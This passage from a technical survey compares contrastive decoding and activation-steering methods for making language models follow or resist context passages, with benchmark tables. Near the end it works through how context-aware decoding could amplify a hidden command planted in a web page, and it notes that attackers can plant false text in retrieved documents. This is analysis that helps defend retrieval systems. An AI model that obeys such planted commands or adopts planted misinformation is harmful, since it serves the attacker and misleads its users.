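The methods can also work together, and Li and colleagues point out that ITI is compatible with any decoding algorithm. Let $s$ be the change that a vector makes to the logits with the passage, and $s'$ the change without it. Applying CAD to the steered model gives

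$$(1+\alpha)\big[z(c,x)+s\big] - \alpha\big[z(x)+s'\big] = z(c,x) + \alpha\big[z(c,x)-z(x)\big] + s + \alpha(s-s')$$

If the vector has the same effect on both prompts, its contribution is $s$. But a vector that makes the model rely on a passage should have little effect when the prompt contains no passage. In that case $s'$ is close to zero, and CAD multiplies the steering effect by $1+\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the effect doubles, so a steering strength that works well alone could be too high when combined with CAD.

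Another way to combine the two ideas is to alter the activations in the comparison run only. Lee and colleagues mention a method that contrasts the model with a copy whose retrieval heads (the attention heads that copy information from the prompt) are switched off. Both runs use the same passage, so the contrast isolates what those heads contribute.

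## Head-to-head test results

DeCoRe is the method Lee and colleagues mention that contrasts a model's outputs with those it gives when its retrieval heads are switched off. The *DeCoRe* paper (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compares it with CAD and ITI on the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3-Instruct. CAD made both models follow counterfactual passages more often. ITI made the 8B model worse at nearly everything except the truthfulness test that supplied ITI's training data. Other studies rank CAD well below newer kinds of activation steering, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which questions they test.

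### ITI with its original truth directions

Gema and colleagues downloaded versions of the two models that already had the ITI vectors stored in their weights. The vectors came from TruthfulQA, so they were chosen without any context passages.

| Test | 8B | + ITI | + CAD | + DeCoRe | 70B | + ITI | + CAD | + DeCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 60.6 | 51.1 | 74.2 | 66.1 | 76.1 | 74.8 | 84.7 | 79.8 |
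| Natural Questions, ordinary passage | 69.7 | 56.2 | 69.8 | 70.7 | 71.1 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 72.7 |
| XSum summaries (factKB) | 47.6 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 66.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 65.6 | 65.5 |
| MuSiQue with passages and reasoning | 69.8 | 38.3 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 74.9 |
| MemoTrap | 65.9 | 62.7 | – | 74.1 | 68.5 | 71.2 | – | 74.1 |
| Natural Questions, no passage | 29.0 | 22.1 | – | 29.0 | 40.1 | 38.6 | – | 40.5 |
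| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 44.6 | 66.1 | – | 53.0 | 66.5 | 56.9 | – | 49.1 |

MuSiQue questions require combining several facts, and in this version the models reasoned step by step before answering. Gema and colleagues ran CAD only on tasks that had a separate passage to remove. They could also have run it on MemoTrap, as the original CAD experiments did by treating the instruction as the context.

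ITI's stored shift seems to have damaged the 8B model generally. The model's score fell by 9.5 points on NQ-Swap and by 13.5 points on ordinary passages, and it also answered fewer questions correctly with no passage. A truth direction that pulls the model back to memorized facts could explain the NQ-Swap loss, but probably not the other two. On a test of instructions such as a minimum length, the share of prompts it fully obeyed fell from 70.2% to 52.3%. Its predictions also became less certain, with the average entropy per token in summaries rising from 0.41 to 0.65. The 70B model's scores changed by less than 3 points on every row except TruthfulQA.

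On TruthfulQA, the 8B model's gain of 21.5 points probably overstates ITI's effect, because ITI's directions came from the same collection of questions. The 70B model's loss of 9.5 points may be partly a scoring error. Without ITI, that model replied "I have no comment" to 53% of the questions, so at most 47% of its replies were real answers, yet 66.5% were scored as both true and informative. The judge must have scored many refusals as informative. ITI cut refusals to 38%, so fewer replies could gain credit through this error.

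Li and colleagues had called transfer to other datasets the most important open question about ITI. In these two downloaded models, ITI mostly did not transfer. However, Gema and colleagues did not adjust the strength of the shift, and a weaker one might have done less harm.

CAD had few side effects on the Llama models, but more on Mistral-7B. It raised Mistral's NQ-Swap score from 65.2% to 76.1% but lowered its score on ordinary Natural Questions by 1.3 points. On MuSiQue, it lowered Mistral's score by 7.9 points when the model answered directly and raised it by 3.9 points when it reasoned first.

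### Contrasting a model with a weakened copy

DeCoRe itself keeps CAD's formula but changes the model in the comparison run instead of the prompt:

1. Hide a fact in a long text, ask the model to repeat it, and score each attention head by how often it copies the right tokens.
2. Make a comparison model by setting the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero.
3. For each new token, run both models on the same full prompt.
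4. Combine their predictions, using the entropy $H$ of the ordinary prediction as the strength:

$$\tilde p(y) \propto p(y)^{1+H}\; p_{\text{masked}}(y)^{-H}$$

The method applies the most contrast when the model is uncertain and almost none when it is confident. It works on tests like MemoTrap without anyone having to decide which part of the prompt counts as context.

On NQ-Swap, DeCoRe gained much less than CAD. This is probably because the masked model still uses the passage through its remaining heads, so subtracting its prediction also subtracts part of the passage's effect. The entropy rule isn't the main reason, because even the best fixed strength ($\alpha = 1$) gave the 8B model only 64.9%. On ordinary passages, where there is less to gain from strongly increasing the passage's influence, DeCoRe did slightly better than CAD.

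Some of the benefit of masking retrieval heads may have little to do with retrieval. On MuSiQue without reasoning, masking 100 random heads in the comparison model raised the 8B model's score from 58.8% to 61.8%, about as much as masking the best number of retrieval heads (62.0%). The choice of heads mattered more with reasoning, where masking ten retrieval heads gave 74.5% and masking random heads never averaged more than 70.4%.

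### ITI with directions from knowledge conflicts

A fairer test of ITI would select its heads and compute its directions from examples of following the context. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) came closest to this in *IRCAN*, where they fitted ITI separately to each of three conflict datasets and compared it with CAD. One dataset was MemoTrap. The other two contain multiple-choice commonsense questions, each with an explanation ChatGPT wrote to support a wrong option, and the scorer counts that option as correct.

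The table gives the share of MemoTrap quotes that ended as instructed.

| Method | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2-7B | Amber-7B | Llama-3-8B | LLaMA-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 24.5 | 25.0 | 20.3 | 27.1 |
| ITI, probe direction | 26.0 | 31.8 | 20.3 | 18.3 | 23.0 |
| ITI, mean shift | 0.0 | 31.3 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 22.6 |
| CAD | 24.5 | 44.6 | 36.1 | 39.7 | 39.2 |
| IRCAN | 24.7 | 56.1 | 41.2 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
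| IRCAN and CAD | 27.1 | 61.8 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 58.6 |

ITI clearly helped only LLaMA-2-7B, and CAD improved that model almost three times as much. ITI did not raise average scores on the multiple-choice datasets. On the first, four chat models averaged 40.3% without intervention, 40.0% with ITI using the probe direction, 30.0% with ITI using the mean shift, and 47.3% with CAD. On the second, the averages were 64.2%, 64.1%, 60.6% and about 75%, in the same order.

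With the mean shift, Gemma and Amber scored zero because they produced neither the requested ending nor the familiar one, which suggests the shift was far too strong for them. At the same $\alpha$, a mean shift usually moves activations further than a probe direction does, so it would break a model at a lower $\alpha$. This may be why the mean shift did worse than the probe direction here, whereas Li and colleagues found that it did better on TruthfulQA.

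The training examples may also have been unsuitable. Shi, Jin and colleagues describe joining each question to an answer and recording the heads' outputs at the last token, as in the original method. If the joined text left out the passage or instruction, the probe had no information about which answer the context supports. In that case, it could still have learned to distinguish familiar proverbs from unfamiliar ones on MemoTrap, but it would have had little to learn from on the other datasets. The experiment is therefore evidence against applying ITI directly to knowledge conflicts, but it doesn't rule out a version trained on prompts that include the passage.

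IRCAN, their own method, changes individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks. For each neuron, let $v_q$ be its activation with the question alone and $v_{c,q}$ its activation with the context. They move the activation gradually from one value to the other and add up the effect on the probability $P$ of the correct answer:

$$\mathrm{Attr} = (v_{c,q} - v_q)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v\,=\,v_q + t(v_{c,q}-v_q)} dt$$

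The method then picks the neurons that score highly in the most examples and multiplies their weights by a constant. Unlike a steering vector, this has no effect when the neuron is inactive. Like CAD, it multiplies an effect the context already has, but inside the network. On MemoTrap, combining it with CAD beat either method alone on all five models.

### Steering with sparse features

Activation steering did much better against CAD once researchers stopped adding whole difference vectors and chose narrower features. They find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary. In the notation of Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, it turns an activation $h$ into a longer list of numbers $z$ and then rebuilds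 $h$ from it:

$$z = \sigma\big(W(h - b) + b'\big), \qquad h \approx b + \sum_i z_i f_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function whose output is never negative. Each $f_i$ is a fixed vector, called a feature, and $z_i$ is the amount of it in the current activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes nonzero entries in $z$, so most features are absent from any given activation. The dictionary can have more than 100,000 features for a residual stream of about 4,000 numbers. Each number in the residual stream helps represent many things, but ideally each feature represents one recognizable thing.

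SPARE, the method Zhao and colleagues propose, uses the dictionary to edit the activation at the last token of the prompt:

1. Run the model on questions with conflicting passages and separate the cases where it gave the passage's answer from those where it gave the memorized one.
2. Compute the mutual information between each feature and the model's choice, a measure of how well the feature predicts it, and keep the highest-scoring features.
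3. Record the average amount $\bar z_{C,i}$ of each feature that accompanies passage answers, and the average $\bar z_{M,i}$ of each feature that accompanies memorized answers.
4. To steer toward the passage, remove memory features and add passage features:

$$z_i^- = \min(z_i,\, \bar z_{M,i}), \qquad z_i^+ = \max(\bar z_{C,i} - z_i,\, 0)$$

$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_i (z_i^+ - z_i^-)\, f_i$$

Suppose a memory feature averages 2. At $\alpha = 1$, the edit removes 2 if the feature's current value is 3, but only 0.5 if its value is 0.5. For a passage feature that averages 4, the edit adds 3 if the current value is 1 and nothing if it is 5. So the shift differs from prompt to prompt, unlike the shift in ContextFocus. Swapping the two sets of features steers the model toward memory.

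The table gives exact-match results for Llama-3-8B. Activation addition adds the difference between the activations for two prompts. A task vector comes from activations recorded on worked examples. "Demonstrations" are examples in the prompt that show the model which source to use.

| Method | Toward passage, NQ-Swap | Toward passage, Macnoise | Toward memory, NQ-Swap | Toward memory, Macnoise |
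|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 69.4 | 26.6 | 19.0 |
| Task vector | 41.9 | 88.5 | 24.2 | 21.2 |
| Activation addition | 51.9 | 73.0 | 37.9 | 26.2 |
| CAD | 65.7 | 78.7 | 33.7 | 28.6 |
| Demonstrations | 73.4 | 51.8 | 43.7 | 29.5 |
| SPARE | 77.7 | 92.2 | 47.5 | 30.7 |

CAD steered models toward the passage better than activation addition did on both datasets and all three models, though the difference was only 0.4 points for Llama-2-7B on Macnoise. SPARE beat CAD in every case. But the kind of dataset could matter as much as the kind of method. The task vector beat CAD by almost 10 points on Macnoise but had no effect on NQ-Swap, and on Gemma-2-9B it did not change the Macnoise score. Demonstrations raised the NQ-Swap score by 31 points and lowered the Macnoise score by 18.

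Making the edit depend on the prompt seemed essential. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the amounts in step 4 with fixed averages, the results were close to those without steering. Adding passage features without removing memory features gave worse results than no steering. When they only removed memory features, the model gave neither the passage's answer nor the memorized one.

SPARE gained far less in a later test by other researchers. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou and colleagues found that it raised the share of NQ-Swap answers that followed the passage by 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 15.7 for Gemma-2-9B. The original paper reported gains of 35.0 points for Llama-3-8B and 27.8 for Gemma-2-9B. Lou and colleagues didn't test CAD, but they tested CK-PLUG, which also changes the next-token probabilities. On NQ-Swap, the average gains over four models were 11.5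 points for CK-PLUG, 11.7 for SPARE and 13.2 for their own steering vector. On Macnoise, the averages were 7.4, 9.5 and 10.2. Steering's advantage was therefore much smaller than Zhao and colleagues reported.

CK-PLUG also did well on the more realistic tasks in the same study, beating the unsteered model in all 28 combinations of model and task. ContextFocus beat the unsteered model in 20. Lou and colleagues' own vector did so in all 28 and scored above CK-PLUG in 25.

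### Questions where the model had ignored the passage

The largest reported gap between the two families comes from *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Its test used only NQ-Swap and Macnoise questions on which the model had given the original answer despite the altered passage. The paper measured how often each method changed that answer to the passage's answer, with Qwen3-14B as the judge.

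Their method, Key Path Identification (KPI), starts from a suspicion that SPARE edits too many features. It can take more than 50 in one layer, and when Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried features one at a time on Gemma-2-9B, some worked better alone than SPARE's full set. A feature can predict the model's choice merely because an influential feature activates it. KPI sorts them out in four steps:

1. Take the features that are more active when the model follows the passage, strengthen each one separately, and record which other features rise most as a result.
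2. Count how many features raise each feature. Those with the highest counts become the key features.
3. Find the layer where a key feature has the strongest effect by itself, and keep the key features in that layer and the ones before it.
4. Add their vectors to the activations at the last token of the prompt, at a large fixed strength.

This leaves eight features on Gemma. The strongest increased later layers' attention to the answer's tokens in the passage, as one would hope from a method that makes a model use its context.

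The table gives the percentage of failures corrected. STA is another sparse-feature method. The first row isn't exactly zero because the judge varies slightly from run to run.

| Method | NQ-Swap, Llama-3-8B | NQ-Swap, Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Swap, Gemma-2-9B | Macnoise, Llama-3-8B | Macnoise, Llama-3.1-8B | Macnoise, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
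| Demonstrations | 22.8 | 16.0 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 15.5 | 7.5 |
| CAD | 8.2 | 14.7 | 11.5 | 16.8 | 14.8 | 17.0 |
| STA | 61.2 | 24.0 | 31.7 | 47.2 | 38.3 | 14.8 |
| SPARE | 68.8 | 48.8 | 69.5 | 55.7 | 54.3 | 43.0 |
| KPI | 72.8 | 50.7 | 79.3 | 63.8 | 58.5 | 75.8 |

CAD corrected 8 to 17% of the failures, while SPARE and KPI corrected 43 to 79%. CAD should do poorly on a test like this, because at $\alpha = 1$ it corrects an answer only if the passage has already cut the memorized answer's lead by more than half. A test made of failures leaves out every question where the passage eliminated that lead and keeps all those where it barely reduced it. The success of SPARE and KPI suggests that the passage's answer was often available inside the network even when it had little effect on the output. Activation shifts should have the advantage in those cases.

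KPI also casts doubt on Zhao and colleagues' finding that fixed or purely additive edits don't work, since KPI adds the same vectors to every prompt and removes nothing. Those edits probably failed in the earlier study more because of the features or strengths it used than because of a general problem with fixed vectors.

An application can't tell in advance which answers are failures, so it also matters whether a method preserves correct answers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues therefore also ran SPARE and KPI on questions without a conflict, which the models had answered correctly 99.6% of the time on average. SPARE reduced this to 84.9% and KPI to 96.6%. The lowest accuracy was 76.8%, for SPARE on Gemma with NQ-Swap questions. The study shows that CAD corrects fewer failures, but not whether it also breaks fewer correct answers, because they didn't test CAD on these questions.

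These figures give a rough threshold for when steering is worthwhile. Averaged over the six columns and allowing for the judge's variation, SPARE corrected about 55% of the failures and spoiled about 15% of the good answers, so it raises overall accuracy only if the unsteered model ignores more than about 21% of its passages. KPI corrected about 65% and spoiled 3%, which puts its threshold at about 4%. Small open models ignore more than that on NQ-Swap, but in few applications do most passages conflict with what the model learned in training.

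### Relevant, conflicting and irrelevant passages in one test

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven techniques on 11 models, using a mix of passages that supported the right answer, contradicted the model's memory or had nothing to do with the question. It did not test CAD or ITI, but it included a similar method for each. ACD is similar to CAD and, like COIECD, combines predictions made with and without the passage. PH3 is similar to ITI and suppresses attention heads, either those that bring in memorized facts or those that bring in the context.

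A model scores on the first two kinds of passage by giving the passage's answer. On irrelevant passages, it scores by giving the same answer it gave without a passage. Hagström and colleagues chose each method's settings on separate data to maximize the average score across all three kinds, unless the method came with its own tuning procedure.

The tests used three datasets. CounterFact consists of single-sentence statements, such as one giving a false birthplace for Barack Obama. Natural Questions supplied longer passages from Wikipedia. The conflicting passages had their answers swapped, and the irrelevant passage was another paragraph from the same article. In DRUID, the model must decide whether evidence found on the web supports a claim.

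No method was best overall. On Natural Questions and DRUID, every method's average gain across all passage types was close to zero. Suppressing memory heads with PH3 helped when the passage contradicted the model's memory but did considerable harm when the passage was irrelevant. ACD did the opposite. Both methods change how much weight the model gives to a passage, but neither reliably detects how much weight the passage should get.

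The conflicts in CounterFact are short false sentences, and they were misleadingly easy. Prompting, fine-tuning and PH3 all reached nearly 100% on them, but none improved nearly as much on the other datasets. Testing on CounterFact alone would have suggested that all three methods solve the problem.

Hagström and colleagues also looked for combinations of model and method that no other combination beat at both using relevant passages and resisting irrelevant ones. On Natural Questions, these included a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 74.2% on relevant passages and 46.3% on irrelevant ones; the instruction-tuned 32B model with ACD (67.7% and 57.4%); and a 7B model that checked relevance and faithfulness in separate steps (59.1% and 73.3%). PH3 didn't qualify on any dataset. COIECD qualified once, with a perfect score on irrelevant DRUID passages, but only about 17 of DRUID's 4,302 test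 items are irrelevant.

### Why CAD's rank changes from study to study

Three of these studies tested CAD on NQ-Swap with a version of Llama-3-8B, and CAD looks much more effective in some than in others. The last column shows the net share of errors that CAD removed.

| Study | Questions | How an answer counts as correct | Without CAD | With CAD | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | all | exact match | 42.7 | 65.7 | 40% |
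| Gema and colleagues (Instruct version) | all | contains the answer | 60.6 | 74.2 | 35% |
| Zhang, Sun and colleagues | only those answered from memory | model as judge | 0.3 | 8.2 | 8% |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between the first and last rows. Without any intervention, Zhao and colleagues' model gave the passage's answer 42.7% of the time and the memorized one 26.6% of the time. The remaining 30.7% of outputs matched neither. CAD's entire 23-point gain could have come from these outputs, for example by turning long answers into short ones. Zhang, Sun and colleagues excluded such outputs from their test. A gain of this kind would also fit the original CAD experiments, where models without instruction training improved even on ordinary passages. It can't be the full explanation, though, because CAD removed 35% of the errors in Gema and colleagues'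 test, where a longer answer still counts as correct.

NQ-Swap and Macnoise also give credit only for following the passage. Jiang and colleagues distinguish questions where the passage corrects the model's memory from those where it misleads the model or agrees with its memory. A method that ignores this distinction looks best on tests where the distinction doesn't matter. It does matter in the tests that produced CUB's near-zero averages and CAD's losses on passages that agree with the model's memory.

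Changing the prompt can affect a model's score more than most of the methods do. In Zhao and colleagues' NQ-Swap test, Llama-3-8B's score without intervention had a spread of plus or minus 8.4 points, almost as much as the 9.2 points gained from activation addition. On Macnoise, Gemma-2-9B without steering gave the passage's answer 59.3% of the time in Zhao and colleagues' test and 25.4% of the time in Lou and colleagues' test. Zhao and colleagues put three worked examples in the prompt and scored by exact match, while Lou and colleagues used an instruction-tuned version of the model and didn't count outputs that also contained the memorized answer. In Lou and colleagues' NQ-Swap test, going from one context to eight raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of passage answers from 49.4% to 73.5% without steering, four times the gain from their steering vector with a single context.

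Studies also use different strengths for CAD. Shi and colleagues found that $\alpha = 0.5$ robustly improved results on all the datasets where they compared strengths, but they used 1 for knowledge conflicts. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) reports results at 0.9. If the passage reduces the wrong answer's logit lead over the right one by 60%, CAD favors the right answer at 0.9 or 1 but still favors the wrong one at 0.5. Studies that use different strengths are therefore in effect testing different methods.

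CAD's benefit varies less between models when measured by the share of errors removed than by points gained. In Gema and colleagues' tests on NQ-Swap, it added 13.6 points for the 8B Llama, 10.9 for Mistral-7B and 8.6 for the 70B Llama, but removed between 31% and 36% of the errors in each case. The 70B Llama gained fewer points than the 8B because it had fewer errors to begin with. Qwen2-7B was an exception, with only 19% of its errors removed.

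Researchers also tend to get the best results from their own methods. SPARE, ContextFocus and CoCoA all did worse in other researchers' retests than in their own papers. Careful tuning of the baselines reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Zhao and colleagues chose settings for SPARE and its competitors on the same development data, and still reported a lead over CAD that nobody else has measured under the same conditions. All four studies here that tested CAD used it as a baseline, and only Gema and colleagues reported that it beat their own method on NQ-Swap. CUB, which promotes no new technique, found no overall winner.

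## Misleading passages, long answers and access to current models

In tests such as NQ-Swap and ConFiQA, the passage is supposed to override the model's memory. A method that does well on them will also make a model repeat the errors in a web page. Whether that is acceptable depends on where the passage came from and what the user wants to know.

### When the passage should override memory

The passage may be newer than the training data, like the document about Argentina's third World Cup. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) included 238 questions about news from March 2024 that a model could not properly answer without the article. The passage may also be private, such as a company's contract, so the model has no useful memory of it. Or the user may want to know what a document claims, whether or not it is true.

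Retrieval can return bad documents. Wu and colleagues mention Google's search summaries, which told people to put glue on pizza, presumably because of an erroneous or satirical web page. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) describes how hospital staff may copy a diagnostic error from one note to the next until it reads like confirmed history. An attacker can also plant false text. Lee and colleagues warn that a system using factorized contrastive decoding should first check any passages from sources it doesn't control.

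CAD can't check whether a passage is true, and neither can any other rule that uses only the probabilities with and without the passage. If a true correction and a false claim shift those probabilities equally, the rule treats them alike. Telling them apart requires other information, such as where the text came from.

### How often models adopt false passages

Wu and colleagues asked six models 1,294 questions, with and without a document, and altered the answer in the document by varying amounts. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer when only its memory was right and when only the document was right.

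| Model | False document, memory right | True document, memory wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o followed true documents equally often, but GPT-4o followed false ones about twice as often as Claude Opus did. A model can therefore resist false documents without ignoring true ones. An implausible claim is one clue that a document is false. The maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation is 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It accepted 45 mg from an altered document, but answered 20 mg again when the document gave 300 mg. Models were also more likely to adopt the document's answer when they had assigned a low probability to their own.

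The problem continued after 2024. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 abandoned correct knowledge in 57% and 56% of cases, respectively, when everything they retrieved was false. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested the newer GPT-5.4 by adding one sentence to each of 8,627 medical multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.4 chose a wrong option 21% of the time when the sentence was a fabricated clinical claim supporting that option, and 49% of the time when the sentence simply asserted that the option was correct. An assertion from an authority raised the rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points, compared with only 4 for the same kind of assertion from the patient.

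False worked examples can be even more persuasive. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models several examples of a pseudoscientific rule, then asked a question whose correct answer followed the real rule. The wording hinted that the false rule was, for instance, someone's personal theory. GPT-5.6 Sol still applied the false rule 40% of the time, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 82% of the time.

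### What CAD and steering do with a false passage

Jiang and colleagues tested CAD on false passages. For each of four models without instruction training, they took 400 questions that the model reliably answered from memory and put a wrong answer of the same type into the supporting text. The models still gave the right answer 1.0 to 5.3% of the time with ordinary greedy decoding, and 0.25 to 0.75% of the time with CAD at $\alpha = 1$. Part of the drop may come from CAD's formatting failures, because the scoring required an exact match.

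The models already followed nearly every false passage, so CAD could hardly do more harm here. When the text named Lyon as the capital of France, all four models changed their answer from "Paris" to "Lyon" even without CAD.

The risk is greater when a model would otherwise reject the passage. In the KPI experiments, a model failed if it kept the original answer, which is normally the true one. The steering methods SPARE and KPI overturned far more of these answers than CAD did. These results suggest that steering is better than CAD at making models follow context, but also makes them more likely to accept misinformation.

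For the 300 mg dose, CAD probably wouldn't change the model's answer, because it only multiplies the passage's effect, which is small. Steering with a strong context vector might override the answer. Steering can also make the model favor its memory over the passage, as SPARE does when its two sets of features are swapped, but someone first has to decide which to favor.

CAD could also amplify planted instructions. Suppose a hidden command in a web page raises the probability that the model starts to obey it from 0.001 to 0.30. Without CAD, the model would still ignore the command most of the time. CAD's comparison prompt omits the page, so at $\alpha = 1$ the score for obeying is $0.30 \times 300 = 90$, compared with about 0.49 for everything else. The probability of obeying rises above 99%, or to about 90% at $\alpha = 0.5$. A comparison prompt that keeps the page, as in Instructive Decoding,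 should amplify the command less because the command appears in both prompts. These are predictions from the formulas, and Jiang and colleagues tested false facts, not commands.

### Routing by confidence

Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), which Jiang and colleagues propose, can move the prediction toward either source. It uses their form of the CAD formula, where $\tau = 0$ is memory, $\tau = 1$ is the ordinary prediction with the passage and larger values are CAD. For each token it sets

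$$\tau = \begin{cases} 1 + \mathrm{JSD} & \text{if the top token is more likely with the passage than the top token without it} \\ 1 - \mathrm{JSD} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictions. The method thus favors whichever source makes the model more confident.

No fixed $\tau$ could handle both corrective and false passages well. When Jiang and colleagues raised $\tau$ from 0 to 0.75 for Llama-3-8B, the model's accuracy rose from 2% to 71% on passages that corrected its memory but fell from 92% to 18% on false passages. The table compares ARR with greedy decoding and CAD.

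| Model | False passage: greedy | CAD | ARR | Correcting passage: greedy | CAD | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.5 | 0.8 | 33.3 | 59.5 | 21.8 | 75.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 | 0.3 | 22.5 | 91.3 | 70.5 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 0.3 | 15.8 | 89.5 | 25.8 | 85.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.8 | 0.5 | 17.0 | 86.5 | 66.0 | 84.3 |

ARR resists false passages far better than CAD, though it still fails on at least two thirds of them. For three of the four models, it lost 2 to 4 points on the correcting passages. It lost more on unaltered Natural Questions, where Qwen2.5-7B fell from 60.4% with greedy decoding to 48.4% with ARR.

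A model's confidence is also an unreliable sign of truth when its memory is out of date. In the Argentina example, the top token has a probability of 0.80 without the document and 0.50 with it, so ARR sets $\tau$ to about 0.86 and gives the outdated answer, "Two". Tao and Agrawal's No-Worse CAD makes the same mistake.

### Intent-Guided Decoding

Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in another paper titled *When Context Misleads*, present Intent-Guided Decoding (IGD), which uses the user's instruction to choose which source to favor. It has a strict mode for users who want an answer from the document and a truth mode for users who want the correct answer even if the document is wrong.

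IGD makes three kinds of prediction. One uses the user's full prompt. Another uses a short snippet of the passage and an instruction to follow it. The third uses no passage and averages over three wordings of the question prompt. It then proceeds in two stages:

1. Draft a short answer from the snippet and another from memory. If they differ, return the memory answer at once when three conditions hold: the three memory prompts largely agree, they make the memory answer at least three times as likely as the passage's, and the user's prompt makes it at least as likely. (These likelihoods are averages per token.)
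2. Otherwise, write the answer token by token, using

$$p(y) \propto p_{\text{user}}(y)\left[\frac{p_{\text{passage}}(y)}{p_{\text{memory}}(y)}\right]^{\lambda}$$

A positive $\lambda$ favors the passage and a negative one favors memory. If the user and passage prompts were identical, a positive $\lambda$ would give CAD. IGD computes it as

$$\lambda = \lambda_{\max}\; a\; q\,(2\pi - 1), \qquad \pi = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{d}{1-d} + \log\frac{r_{\text{passage}}}{r_{\text{memory}}}\right)$$

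Here $a$ rises from 0 to 1 as the passage and memory predictions diverge, $r$ measures how confident each prediction is, and $q$ reduces the correction when the favored source looks unreliable. The number $d$ represents the user's intent and is 0.9 in strict mode and 0.3 in truth mode. If both predictions are equally confident, $2\pi - 1$ is $+0.8$ in strict mode and $-0.4$ in truth mode. Truth mode favors the passage only if the passage prediction is more than 2.3 times as confident as the memory prediction.

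Jin and colleagues tested five models on three question sets with true passages and three with false ones. The table gives the average accuracy with ordinary decoding and with IGD. The instructions were the same for both, so the gains come from the decoding. In the last column, the passage's false answer counts as correct because the user asked for it.

| Model | Truth mode, false passage | Memory alone, same questions | Truth mode, true passage | Strict mode, false passage |
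|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.3 → 65.7 | 70.3 | 84.7 → 82.3 | 81.7 → 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.0 → 73.9 | 81.8 | 86.2 → 81.4 | 82.5 → 90.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.6 → 58.8 | 66.6 | 83.7 → 79.7 | 78.4 → 82.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.4 → 42.6 | 60.3 | 71.9 → 69.1 | 79.4 → 81.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 32.5 → 56.9 | 61.1 | 81.3 → 77.3 | 81.3 → 84.4 |

The first column also shows that an instruction to be skeptical achieved little by itself. Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of the NQ-Swap questions correctly from memory, but only 42.0% when given a false passage and a warning that it might be misleading.

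IGD recovered much of this loss. With this averaging, truth mode gives a net benefit once about 5 to 15% of the passages are false, depending on the model. That threshold depends on the false passages being about facts the model knows well, as most of those in the test were.

The stage that returns memorized answers is risky when the model's memory is out of date. In the Argentina example, "Two" is 16 times as likely as "Three" without the document and 1.25 times as likely with it. If the three memory prompts agree, truth mode returns "Two" without using the document further. In the false-passage tests, the memorized answer was always the correct one, so those tests could not detect this problem.

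Both stages contributed to the result on Qwen2.5-14B. Without the token-level correction, accuracy on false passages in truth mode fell from 73.7% to 52.8%, and without the first stage it fell to 63.0%. According to the published description, the first stage can only insert memorized answers, so removing it should not have lowered agreement with false passages in strict mode, but agreement fell from 90.1% to 86.0%. Perhaps the software also has a rule that inserts the passage's answer.

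IGD runs five prompts for every token, and its tests cover only short answers. Jin and colleagues compared it with several methods that prompt models to weigh their sources, but not with CAD or steering.

### Longer answers and more documents

When generating a summary, a contrastive method has to keep working over hundreds of tokens, and the summary should rephrase the source instead of copying it. Xu tested CAD at several strengths on ordinary news summaries and on two sets of query-focused summaries, which have to answer a question about the document. The table gives averages over eight models for consistency with the source (factKB) and word overlap with a human-written summary (ROUGE-1).

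| Dataset | factKB, $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.3$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | ROUGE-1, $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.3$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debates (query-focused) | 32.7 | 38.1 | 38.7 | 15.5 | 14.7 | 14.5 |
| PubMedQA (query-focused) | 89.1 | 91.7 | 93.3 | 29.1 | 28.4 | 27.9 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 85.2 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| XSum | 50.1 | 58.0 | 58.1 | 25.2 | 25.3 | 24.8 |

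On the query-focused sets, consistency rose with $\alpha$ while word overlap with the human summaries fell. Xu suggests this is because those summaries are highly abstractive, so staying closer to the source doesn't bring the output closer to them. At Xu's measured speeds, a 300-token summary would take 23 seconds with CAD instead of 13.

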